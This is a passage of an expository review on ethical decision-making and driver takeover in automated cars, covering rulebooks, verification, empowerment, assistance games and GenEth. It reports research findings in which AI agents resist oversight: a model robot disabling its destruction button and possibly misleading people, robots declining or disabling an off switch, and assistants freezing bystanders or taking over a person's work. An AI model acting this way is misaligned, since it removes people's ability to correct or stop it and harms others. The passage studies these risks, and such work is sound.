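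Some newer systems do weigh rules against each other. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research controller that sorts driving rules into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. Ten times a second, it plans the next three seconds of driving and adds a penalty for each breach, with far larger penalties in the higher tiers. A big enough gain in comfort could therefore outweigh a small breach of safety. Breaking the collision-avoidance rule carries the largest penalty, but the only limits the controller cannot break are physical ones on acceleration, steering and speed. It puts following distance in the lowest tier, although RSS starts from it.

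In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the controller's average compliance with sixteen safety and regulatory rules differed from that of the recorded human drivers by only 0.04 percentage points. It did worse on some rules, including a drop of 2.3 points in compliance with speed limits. The controller also records which rules it relaxed and by how much, so an engineer can audit its choices.

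A fixed ranking may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress can matter more than staying on the correct side of the road. The car therefore needs a principle to select the right ranking for each situation.

### A layer for rules and a layer for principles

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) divides a machine's decisions into three layers, one of them for principles. Its examples come from aviation, but the layers also apply to cars.

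| Layer | What it does | In an aircraft | In a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds continuously to the surroundings | Autopilot | Staying in the centre of the lane |
| Rules | Follows explicit rules in normal situations | Rules of the air | Stopping at a red light |
| Principles | Decides what to do when the rules don't fit | Airmanship | Deciding whether to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle |

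The separation lets a regulator check whether the machine follows the rules and ask different questions about the principles. For the principles, Fisher and colleagues ask when the machine should override a rule, how it recognises such a situation, and how it decides what to do instead. They suggest starting from how authorities license people. A driving or flying test covers some of the skills a machine needs, but it doesn't check for qualities that examiners assume people have, such as common sense and a wish to stay alive.

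The reason a machine broke a rule also matters. One car might speed because its map has the wrong speed limit, and another because speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. The two look the same from the roadside, but they need different corrections.

This framework doesn't fit takeovers very well because it uses principles only in exceptional situations. A car that shares the driving has to judge all the time whether to leave the driver in charge, mostly in ordinary situations where nobody is breaking a rule. Its principles layer would have to run continuously.

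### The case against hard-wired rules

Narayanan goes further and argues against building machines around fixed rules at all. Designers can't foresee every situation, and Narayanan argues that a machine with only hard-wired rules has nothing to guide it when it meets a case outside them, or when every available action causes some harm. Narayanan also argues that such a machine isn't really autonomous, because it can do only what its programmers told it to do. Narayanan proposes giving the machine a small set of uncontroversial principles from which it works out its own rules, and built a reasoner of this kind using fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of risk.

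The argument about unforeseen cases is convincing because such cases will never run out, as Marron, Limonad and colleagues explain in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2020). People invent new objects after a car leaves the factory, manufacturers sell cars in places their engineers don't know, and attackers look for what the designers missed. Even ordinary events combine in too many ways to test. Rare events also recur when cars make many trips. Waymo reported more than 14 million robotaxi trips in 2025, according to *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), so something that happens on one trip in a million would have happened about 14 times that year.

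Marron and colleagues still propose rules, but ones that use broad concepts, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". In Japan in 2011, drivers who saw a tsunami coming turned round and drove away. A rule like "get away from danger" would cover that case without mentioning tsunamis. The hard part is then recognising danger, which requires the kind of judgement that Narayanan wants principles to guide.

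The argument about autonomy is weaker. People who would never run over a pedestrian aren't less autonomous because of it. If autonomy means selecting actions without a person choosing each one, a machine can be autonomous within fixed limits. Narayanan's machine also depends on programmers, because people have to supply its first principles and define what counts as high or low risk, as Narayanan acknowledges.

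### What engineers can prove

The usual reply to Narayanan is that engineers can verify rules but mostly can't verify principles. The alternative to proof is testing, which is slow when failures are rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted automated cars to cause no more than one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the software.

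A rule like the RSS safe gap lets engineers avoid much of this. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal verification of RSS, with separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and cars heading towards each other. These theorems cover every combination of speeds and distances that meets the assumptions, which no test programme could do.

Engineers can prove less about principles than about safety rules, but they can still prove something. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies a robot with a "consequence engine", which predicts what each action would do to people and to the robot. The engine keeps the actions that are least bad for people, then narrows those to the ones least bad for the robot. The robot then picks whichever remaining action takes it closest to its goal.

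The simulation placed the robot on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle and two people who might walk into it. Model checking, in which a program works through every possible course of events, proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that nobody ever fell in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person. It did prove that if the robot believed that someone was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that person never fell in.

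This proof covers only how the robot chooses given its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true or whether putting people first in this way is right. In an earlier version with small physical robots, the rescuing robot always saved a single "person", but when there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

The proofs about RSS have similar limits, since they don't show that the sensors measured the gap correctly or that 8 m/s² is the right value for B. Fisher and colleagues describe model checking as "garbage-in, garbage-out". The difference is that people can agree fairly easily on what it means to keep a gap of 79 metres, but would find it much harder to agree on how much danger justifies overriding a driver. Engineers can't verify a requirement until someone has stated it exactly.

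### Breaking traffic rules for safety

People disagree about whether automated cars should ever break traffic rules. Human drivers often break them, and the police usually overlook small breaches. But an automated car records its speed continuously, so it leaves evidence whenever it speeds.

*Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) reviewed published responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which had 178 respondents. Some respondents wanted no exceptions to the speed limit. They argued that any tolerance would become the new limit, and that a car shouldn't begin a manoeuvre it can complete only by speeding. Others would let a car briefly exceed the limit to finish overtaking before oncoming traffic arrives, or to slow down smoothly where the limit drops. Nobody wanted cars to go much faster than the limit, or to speed because a passenger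 asked.

Respondents were more willing to let cars mount the pavement. A majority would accept it as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would accept it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass. Only about a third would accept it to keep traffic moving. Some wanted a person to take control for the manoeuvre, but there may be little time to hand over control.

Gerdes, who worked on the question with Ford, proposes that a car should break the traffic code only when it must to avoid a collision. It may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way, but it may not speed just because other drivers are, or swerve into a driver who has done nothing wrong. Gerdes argues that courts already read the law roughly this way, though this varies by country. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues noted that German law didn't allow speeding even to save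 a life.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts in automated driving about a harder case. A car is taking its passenger to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the law, and the resulting framework allows a car to break the law when that is justified.

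Under Gerdes's test, the car has to stay behind the cyclist because it can avoid a collision by slowing down. The disagreement is over whether delay, or annoyance to the people behind, can justify breaking a rule. Gerdes's answer is much easier to verify. The experts' answer is closer to how people drive, but 18 interviews can't show that the public would accept it from a machine.

Surprising other drivers can be dangerous, and a car can do it by following a rule that people usually bend as well as by breaking one that people usually keep. Reed and colleagues cite a study in which automated cars were 4.8 times as likely as other cars to be hit from behind, perhaps because of where and when they stopped at junctions.

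Reed and colleagues think nobody can list every emergency in advance, so a longer list of exceptions wouldn't solve the problem. They want legislators to consult the public and then define an "ethical goal function", which would score a car's options according to society's values. In effect, it would be a numerical principle with legal force. It would stop each manufacturer from choosing its own values, but legislators would have to agree on numbers for things they now leave to the courts to judge as reasonable or not.

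Other researchers are building exceptions into the rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, describes systems that store each traffic rule with layers of exceptions and can check whether a breach was justified. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) takes a similar approach to the UK Highway Code, in which a simulated car can be excused the penalty for breaking a rule. Both approaches handle only the exceptions that someone has thought of.

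### Putting constraints around principles

Most of these proposals point towards a combined design, in which constraints set the limits and principles choose within them:

1. The machine lists the actions it could take.
2. It discards those that break a constraint.
3. It ranks the rest using its principles and takes the best.
4. If nothing is left, it falls back on a ranking of the forbidden actions, as a rulebook does.

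With this division, if engineers can prove that the constraints are sound, a badly judged principle can make the car annoying or overcautious but can't make it do anything the constraints forbid. Censi and colleagues use this argument to justify letting cars learn local driving habits from data, as long as the safety rules stay at the top of the rulebook.

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) applies the same idea to a learned driving model, checking its candidate actions against numerical versions of Highway Code rules. It calculates stopping distance by multiplying a base distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. A wet road in fog therefore requires no more distance than the worse of those two conditions would alone, so even a simple-looking rule can involve a lot of judgement. Using such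 checks only in training makes breaches less likely but doesn't rule them out. To work as constraints, the checks have to run while the car is driving and block any action that fails.

The combined design can fail in several ways, one of which is that the constraints leave the car no options. Suppose the car ahead brakes, a lorry is close behind, and there is a solid line to the side. Constraints on following distance, hard braking and crossing the line could together forbid every available action. The car then relies on the fallback ranking alone, so the constraints offer no protection in the most dangerous situations.

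A car can also put itself in such a position. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. Each step is legal until the sign is close, and by then the car has no room to finish overtaking or drop back. A check on the next few seconds won't catch this, so the car has to plan beyond the period its constraints cover.

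In other cases, the constraint removes the best option. An absolute ban on crossing solid lines, for example, would prevent a driver from swerving across one to avoid a child. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping absolute constraints few and treating most traffic rules as strong preferences, as Hajieghrary and colleagues do. But designers can no longer rely on the constraints they relax when they write a proof.

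Finally, a machine can apply a sensible constraint correctly and still make a mistake because its information is false, as the driverless car did when it stopped for an empty bag. Its principles couldn't correct the mistake because the constraint had already ruled out driving on. A remote assistant can correct it only if the designers have let the assistant override that constraint.

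## Goals that give the machine a reason to cooperate

Constraints and rulebooks specify what a machine must avoid and which outcomes matter more. A designer can also build cooperation into the machine's objective, so that leaving the driver able to act, or checking before acting, scores better than the alternatives. Researchers have developed two such objectives: empowerment, which rewards the machine for keeping a person able to influence what happens, and the assistance game, which rewards it for satisfying the person's preferences without being told what they are.

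### Measuring what a person can still do

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what the agent later perceives. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, define it as a channel capacity, which in information theory is the most information that a channel can carry. This channel starts at the agent's actions, passes through the world, and ends at the agent's sensors a few moments later. In simplified notation:

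E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action or sequence of actions, S is what the sensors register afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them, meaning the number of bits of information S contains about A. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing actions, so E depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. For an agent at the top of a cliff, being able to jump raises its E. An agent that maximises E still stays at the top, because jumping would remove most of its other options.

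When each action has only one possible outcome, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. If a driver can stay in lane, move left or move right, and the car does exactly what the driver chooses, E is log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. If the car blocks the move to the left, two outcomes remain and E is 1 bit. If the car holds the wheel so that steering has no effect, every choice leads to the same outcome and E is 0 bits.

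Unreliable controls also reduce empowerment. If two manoeuvres remain and the car carries out the wrong one 10% of the time, the driver's empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1. A car therefore scores higher on this measure when it responds predictably. Billings also wanted predictable responses, so that people could notice faults.

### Three versions for three laws

Salge and Polani wanted to capture the intentions behind Asimov's laws without relying on words like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. They defined three versions of empowerment. In each, the robot chooses its own actions to keep that version of empowerment high.

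| Version | Runs from | Runs to | Law it stands in for | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's actions | The person's sensors | First (prevent harm) | The robot protects the person and keeps out of the way |
| Human-to-robot empowerment | The person's actions | The robot's sensors | Second (obey) | The robot stays within the person's influence and responds reliably |
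| Robot empowerment | The robot's actions | The robot's sensors | Third (protect itself) | The robot keeps itself working |

The second law is the loosest match. A robot that always reacts the same way to a gesture lets people learn to direct it, but this is far less than following an order.

In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam bars a person's way, but the robot can stand in the beam unharmed and let the person through. They calculated the person's empowerment for each position of the robot. It was highest when the robot blocked the beam, and low when the robot was right beside the person and got in the way. Far from both, the robot's position made no difference. Blocking the beam became clearly worthwhile only when the person was close enough to cross it, so the robot would help at about the right moment without any rule about lasers. A car with the same objective might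 hold open a gap in the next lane as its driver comes up behind a slow lorry.

In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge describes a video game companion that kept its distance from the player it was supposed to help. Its model treated the player's actions as random, which meant the player might shoot it at any moment. The researchers fixed this by programming it to assume that the player would not take away its empowerment. The companion also occasionally shot the player, because losing a few health points made no difference to what the player could do in the next two or three steps.

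That second fault illustrates the time-horizon caveat, which Salge and Polani call a critical limitation. The designer must choose how far ahead the robot looks, and a short horizon leaves out slow harms. A car that looks three seconds ahead would not take into account that its driver has been awake for twenty hours. A longer horizon would include slow harms, but the computation grows sharply with the horizon and the number of possible actions. Salge gave this as the main reason for not yet putting the framework on a real robot.

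The other main caveat is that the robot needs a model of the person, so it must pick them out from the surroundings and estimate what they can do and perceive. The choice of sensors matters as much as the accuracy of the model. If the model includes only the driver's position, the car will protect only the driver's mobility. Designers must also weigh the three versions against each other, since a strict order with human empowerment first would let tiny gains for the person override everything else.

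### Would more options mean more speed?

Maximising a driver's options can favour speeding, depending on the road. Suppose the driver can hold the current speed or brake at up to 8 m/s², and the sensors register the car's position after ten seconds. At 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the car can end up anywhere from 25 to 200 metres ahead, a range of 175 metres. At 30 m/s (about 67 mph), it can end up from 56 to 300 metres ahead, a range of 244 metres. The longer range contains more distinguishable positions, so on an empty road the faster driver has about 0.5 bits more empowerment, whatever the speed limit.

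If a stationary lorry is 50 metres ahead and there is no room to steer round it, the slower driver can still choose where to stop in the last 25 metres before it. The faster driver needs 56 metres to stop, so the car hits the lorry whatever the driver chooses, and the driver has 0 bits.

The measure therefore favours speed unless the car predicts a hazard, in which case it favours caution. Speed limits exist largely for hazards that nobody foresees, such as a child running out from behind a van. Designers could add a small chance of such events to the car's model and lengthen the horizon to include the options that a serious injury takes away. But the probability and horizon they picked would then mostly determine whether the car speeds.

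A speed limiter also lowers a driver's empowerment, because it removes options even if the driver would never use them. Salge and Polani acknowledge the general problem that laws often restrict what people can do now to prevent damage later, while a short-horizon measure captures only the restriction.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2026) argue in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that channel capacity has no clear connection to achieving goals and ignores human error, social norms and the presence of several people. They instead take all the conditions a person might want to bring about and estimate the person's chance of achieving each one, given how people really behave, with a discount for delay. To calculate the person's power, they raise each chance to an exponent greater than 1 (they suggest 2), add the results and take the base-2 logarithm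 of the sum.

If the driver is certain to achieve each of three goals, the result is log₂(3) again. If the driver achieves each goal only 80% of the time, perhaps because the controls are confusing, the result falls to log₂(3 × 0.8²), or about 0.94 bits. A car can therefore raise the driver's power by making its controls easier to use, without adding options. Too many options can reduce that power, since people choose less well from a long menu.

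This measure also gives a robot a reason to ask for confirmation. In one worked example, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and barely minds waiting. The best policy is to act after one order and one confirmation, because more checks would give the person more chances to reject a correct order by mistake. The robot also gains by making binding commitments, because people plan better when they know how it will react. A robot that maximises channel capacity has no reason to ask for confirmation or make commitments.

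Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. Under most settings of a small mathematical model by Heitzig and Potham, the robot lets a person pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end its help. They also hypothesise that the robot might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped those people coordinate, but they haven't analysed this risk formally. They call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

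The best evidence that empowerment can help real people comes from programming. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. A language model estimated how likely each continuation was in existing programs, and the assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if each successive piece of text were 90% likely and the threshold were 50%, the assistant would write six pieces and stop.

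In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted a larger share of them and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The method estimates empowerment only indirectly, but a car could use the same idea by keeping its lane on a long straight road and leaving the choice of exit to the driver. It would need to give control back well before the exit, because a driver can't take as long to decide as a programmer reviewing a suggestion.

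### Serving preferences the machine doesn't know

Empowerment treats all of a driver's possible goals alike, but drivers usually have a particular one. In an assistance game, the person and the machine act in the same environment and share one score, which depends on the person's goal. Only the person knows the goal at the start, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has condensed the approach into three principles, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) restates. Under these principles, the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. If a driver brakes as the car starts to overtake, the braking is evidence that overtaking was the wrong plan. A car whose fixed goal was to reach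 its destination quickly would treat the same braking as an obstacle.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces deference to a robot's choice between three options. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which scores 0. If the action goes ahead, the robot's score is the action's value to the person, which only the person knows.

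Suppose a car is deciding whether to overtake. Overtaking is worth +10 if the driver wants to get ahead and −20 if the driver is about to take the next exit. The car estimates a 60% chance that the driver wants to get ahead.

1. If the car overtakes without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
2. If it defers to a driver who always judges correctly, the driver allows only the good overtakes, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.
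3. If the driver errs 20% of the time, the driver allows 80% of the good overtakes and 20% of the bad ones. The expected value is 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

Deferring is the best option with either driver, since not overtaking at all is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information about its own objective.

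Now suppose the car has watched the driver overtake on this road many times and is 95% sure.

| Chance that overtaking is right | Overtake without asking | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

With the fallible driver, the car now does better by overtaking at once than by asking. Asking prevents most of the bad overtakes, which gains 0.8 on average, but the driver also wrongly stops a fifth of the good ones, which loses 1.9. In this example, the car stops asking once it is more than about 89% sure that overtaking is good. At 95%, it would ask only a driver who errs less than about 9.5% of the time.

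### When the machine stops asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that a robot should sometimes not let a person switch it off. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving badly, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

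But the car relies on its own estimates, so it won't ask when its confidence is misplaced, which is when it most needs the driver's correction. If it is 95% sure but the true chance is 60%, it overtakes without asking and gets −2 on average, when asking the fallible driver would have given 3.2.

Making the car less confident only partly solves the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They advise representing the uncertainty accurately, which is sensible but hard to do for a driver the car has never met.

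The kind of mistake a person makes also matters. The worked example uses a single error rate, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these two assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors. That choice depends on only five statistics, so designers can at least check whether a given car would defer to a given type of driver.

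Driving also breaks the game's assumption that waiting has no penalty, since a car at 50 mph covers about 45 metres in two seconds. When the car is 95% confident, asking even a perfect judge is worth only 1 point more than acting. If the delay loses more than that, the car should act.

Silence also counts as consent in the game, because the car goes ahead unless the driver switches it off. A sleeping driver never does, so deferring to one has an expected payoff of −2 in the 60% case, the same as not asking. A car that wrongly assumes the driver is a perfect judge would calculate an expected payoff of 6. If silence counts as refusal instead, the car will neither overtake nor brake while the driver sleeps. The car therefore needs driver monitoring to determine what a lack of response means.

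Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note another limit of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information about the objective. A robot with other sources might do better by disabling the switch, learning more, and then deciding for itself. Modern cars have many such sources, including the driver's past trips.

Heitzig and Potham object to assistance games more broadly, because the games assume that a person has one true set of preferences that a machine could identify. People's goals change, and the same behaviour can fit many goals. As a compromise, they suggest that the machine start by treating all goals alike and gradually give more weight to those the person seems to have.

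### A robot that nobody can correct

A machine that infers goals can become impossible to correct even if the person makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with building blocks. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a half-built stack to complete one of two shapes. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot starts out 75% sure that the goal is B.

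The person places a block at the side. Someone building A must do this, and someone building B does it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief in A rises from 25% to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40%. B is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top. If the person starts with the top instead, the robot becomes certain of B and completes it. Whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below a third, it builds the wrong shape whatever the person does.

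The robot can solve this by interpreting the person's actions as deliberate signals. A person who wanted B could have made that unmistakable by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. With this reasoning, the robot completes the right shape whatever it believed at first.

Earlier researchers had worried that such a robot would make mistakes with people who weren't trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds more to what people do, which gives them more control. This is plausible for blocks, but relying on it is riskier in a car, where a driver may drift towards a lane line while reaching for a drink. Their proof also requires every goal to have its own signal, which the person can give without any penalty. An indicator comes close to this for a lane change, but drivers have no equivalent for "I want to stay behind this lorry."

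### Experiments on learning to assist

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the machine has to plan for every goal the person might have and predict how the person will respond to its help. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach up to building houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues did better by training one network to predict the goal and the person's next action, and then using those predictions to plan.

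When working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

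In one variation, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building and doing the work itself. A car rewarded only for its own good driving would have a similar incentive to take control from the driver.

The machine also has to judge when to act on its guess about the person's goal. *MindZero* (2026) tests a helper that watches someone assemble coloured blocks and has to work out which ones they want. The helper can't do much if it infers the goal late, but if it commits early to the wrong goal, it incurs large penalties because it helps with the wrong thing and then has to undo its mistake. On a road, correcting a wrong guess might mean abandoning a lane change halfway.

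Help doesn't always save time, either. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a robot that guesses what its user is trying to do without a list of possible tasks. Participants succeeded about as often and took about as long with its help as when they controlled it directly, though its assistance improved with repetition on tasks outside its library of skills.

A machine's ability to learn to assist also has theoretical limits. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly, where the assistant sees only the person's actions. They give the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee, which is that over time the pair achieves at least about 63% of what the best joint strategy would have achieved. They also prove that guaranteeing a higher share is computationally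 intractable. This is a worst-case result, so a car may do much better on ordinary roads, but its designers can't prove that it will in general.

### The people outside the car

Both objectives serve the person the machine is helping, but neither automatically protects anyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in small simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal. They measured whether the bystander had less influence over events than with an assistant that acted at random.

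| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence: empowerment | Bystander lost influence: goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% of grids | 49% of grids |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The last row has the largest difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing it. The assistant could also cause harm by doing nothing. When a bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, the assistant learned to leave the box there, because freeing the bystander didn't help the user.

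The grids measured only five squares by five, but the same thing could happen on a road. A car could preserve its driver's options by closing a gap that someone on a slip road needs in order to merge.

When Yang and colleagues also rewarded the assistant for the bystander's empowerment, bystanders gained influence in about half of the grids where they had previously lost it, and their influence did not change significantly in the rest. But the user achieved less, and nobody has an obviously correct way to weigh one person's options against another's. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives extra weight to whoever has the least power. When one of its settings is 2, no gain to three other people can make up for taking away one person's last bit of power.

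A car could instead protect other road users with constraints and use empowerment or inferred preferences only to choose among the remaining actions. An RSS safe distance would then stop the car from following a motorcyclist too closely to give its own driver more options. It would help the driver on the slip road less, because the car can close the gap that driver needs to merge while still keeping a safe distance from everyone.

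## Deriving a takeover principle from ethicists' judgements

Empowerment and assistance games leave designers to decide how to weigh a driver's freedom against other people's safety. Designers could instead ask ethicists to judge particular situations and look for a principle that fits their answers. People who disagree about moral theory may still agree on what a car should do when its driver is about to hit a pedestrian.

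*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that derives ethical principles from ethicists' judgements. Michael Anderson is a computer scientist and Susan Leigh Anderson is a philosopher. Their project's website, Machine Ethics, divides the method into four steps: find cases on which people generally agree, work out the relevant features and duties, derive a principle that balances the duties when they conflict, and build the principle into a machine.

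The method assumes that ethicists will agree often enough to supply the cases. Anderson and Anderson expect them to agree more readily on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other. Where ethicists disagree, Anderson and Anderson don't want machines to make the decision. This is hard to avoid in a moving car, because leaving the driver in charge is also a decision.

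*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) takes its moral theory from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross held that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless another overrides it. Defenders of this view say it is intuitively obvious which duty should take priority in a particular case, but they haven't supplied a general principle for deciding. Anderson and Anderson use GenEth to try to infer one from the particular cases.

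### Scoring the two options

In the driving problem, the driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and the car can either take control or not. GenEth represents the problem in four stages:

- **Features.** A feature is anything ethically relevant about an action, such as harm. A positive whole number means that the feature is present, a negative one that it is absent, and a larger number means a stronger degree.
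- **Duties.** Each feature creates a duty either to maximise it or to minimise it.
- **Actions.** An action is a tuple, or ordered list, of numbers that record how far it satisfies or violates each duty.
- **Cases.** A case is the difference between two actions. GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one, as judged by ethicists.

The driving problem has five duties, in this order: prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit, and prevent imminent harm to people. All five are duties to maximise.

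| Case | Take control | Don't take control | Ethicists' choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Don't | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. The driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Don't | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
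| 4. The driver, alone in the car, starts to brake for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind and no way to change lanes | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5. The driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. The driver hasn't begun to brake for a person ahead and can't change lanes | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

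In Case 2, taking control scores two points higher on staying in lane and two points lower on the driver's autonomy. The ethicists' verdict means that staying in lane matters more than autonomy in this case.

The scores already contain a good deal of judgement. In Case 4, the car would presumably hit the bale, because braking suddenly would cause a worse crash from behind. In Case 3, the car infers an emergency from a hospital destination in its navigation system, although a nurse late for work could have the same destination.

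### Learning from the first two cases

GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for logical rules to fit a set of examples. It reverses each case to make a negative example, so Case 2 also produces (0, −2, 2, 0, 0). The principle must accept every original case and reject every reversed one.

A principle consists of one or more clauses, and each clause sets a minimum difference for each duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet every minimum in at least one clause. GenEth starts with minimums so low that any pair of actions passes, and raises them only as far as necessary.

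Cases 1 and 2 involve only the first three duties, so the tuples are shorter at this point:

1. Case 1 gives (0, 0, 2) to accept and (0, 0, −2) to reject. Scores run from −1 to 1, so differences run from −2 to 2.
2. The first clause is (−2, −2, −2), which accepts both.
3. GenEth raises the minimum for autonomy to −1. The clause now rejects the reversed case and still accepts the original.
4. Case 2 gives (0, 2, −2) to accept and (0, −2, 2) to reject. GenEth starts again from (−2, −2, −2) and raises the minimums for lane and autonomy to −1. This rejects both reversed cases, but it also rejects Case 2 itself.
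5. GenEth therefore adds a second clause and raises its minimum for the lane to 1. This clause accepts Case 2 and neither of the reversed cases.

After two cases, an action is preferable if it is at most one point worse on both lane and autonomy, or at least one point better on lane.

Case 3 introduces speed and harm, but the principle doesn't change because it already gives the right answer. Case 4 needs a wider range of scores for collisions and harm, and it adds a clause about collisions and a limit on harm.

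The ethicist doesn't have to choose all the features and ranges in advance. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then change a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or widen the range of an existing feature. This also helps when ethicists disagree, because they can see whether they are using different features, degrees or priorities.

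### The five-clause principle

After all six cases, one action is preferable to the other if it meets at least one of these clauses:

1. It is at least one point better on staying in lane.
2. It is at least one point better on preventing collisions.
3. It is at least one point better on preventing imminent harm.
4. It is at least one point better on keeping within the speed limit, and at most one point worse on preventing harm.
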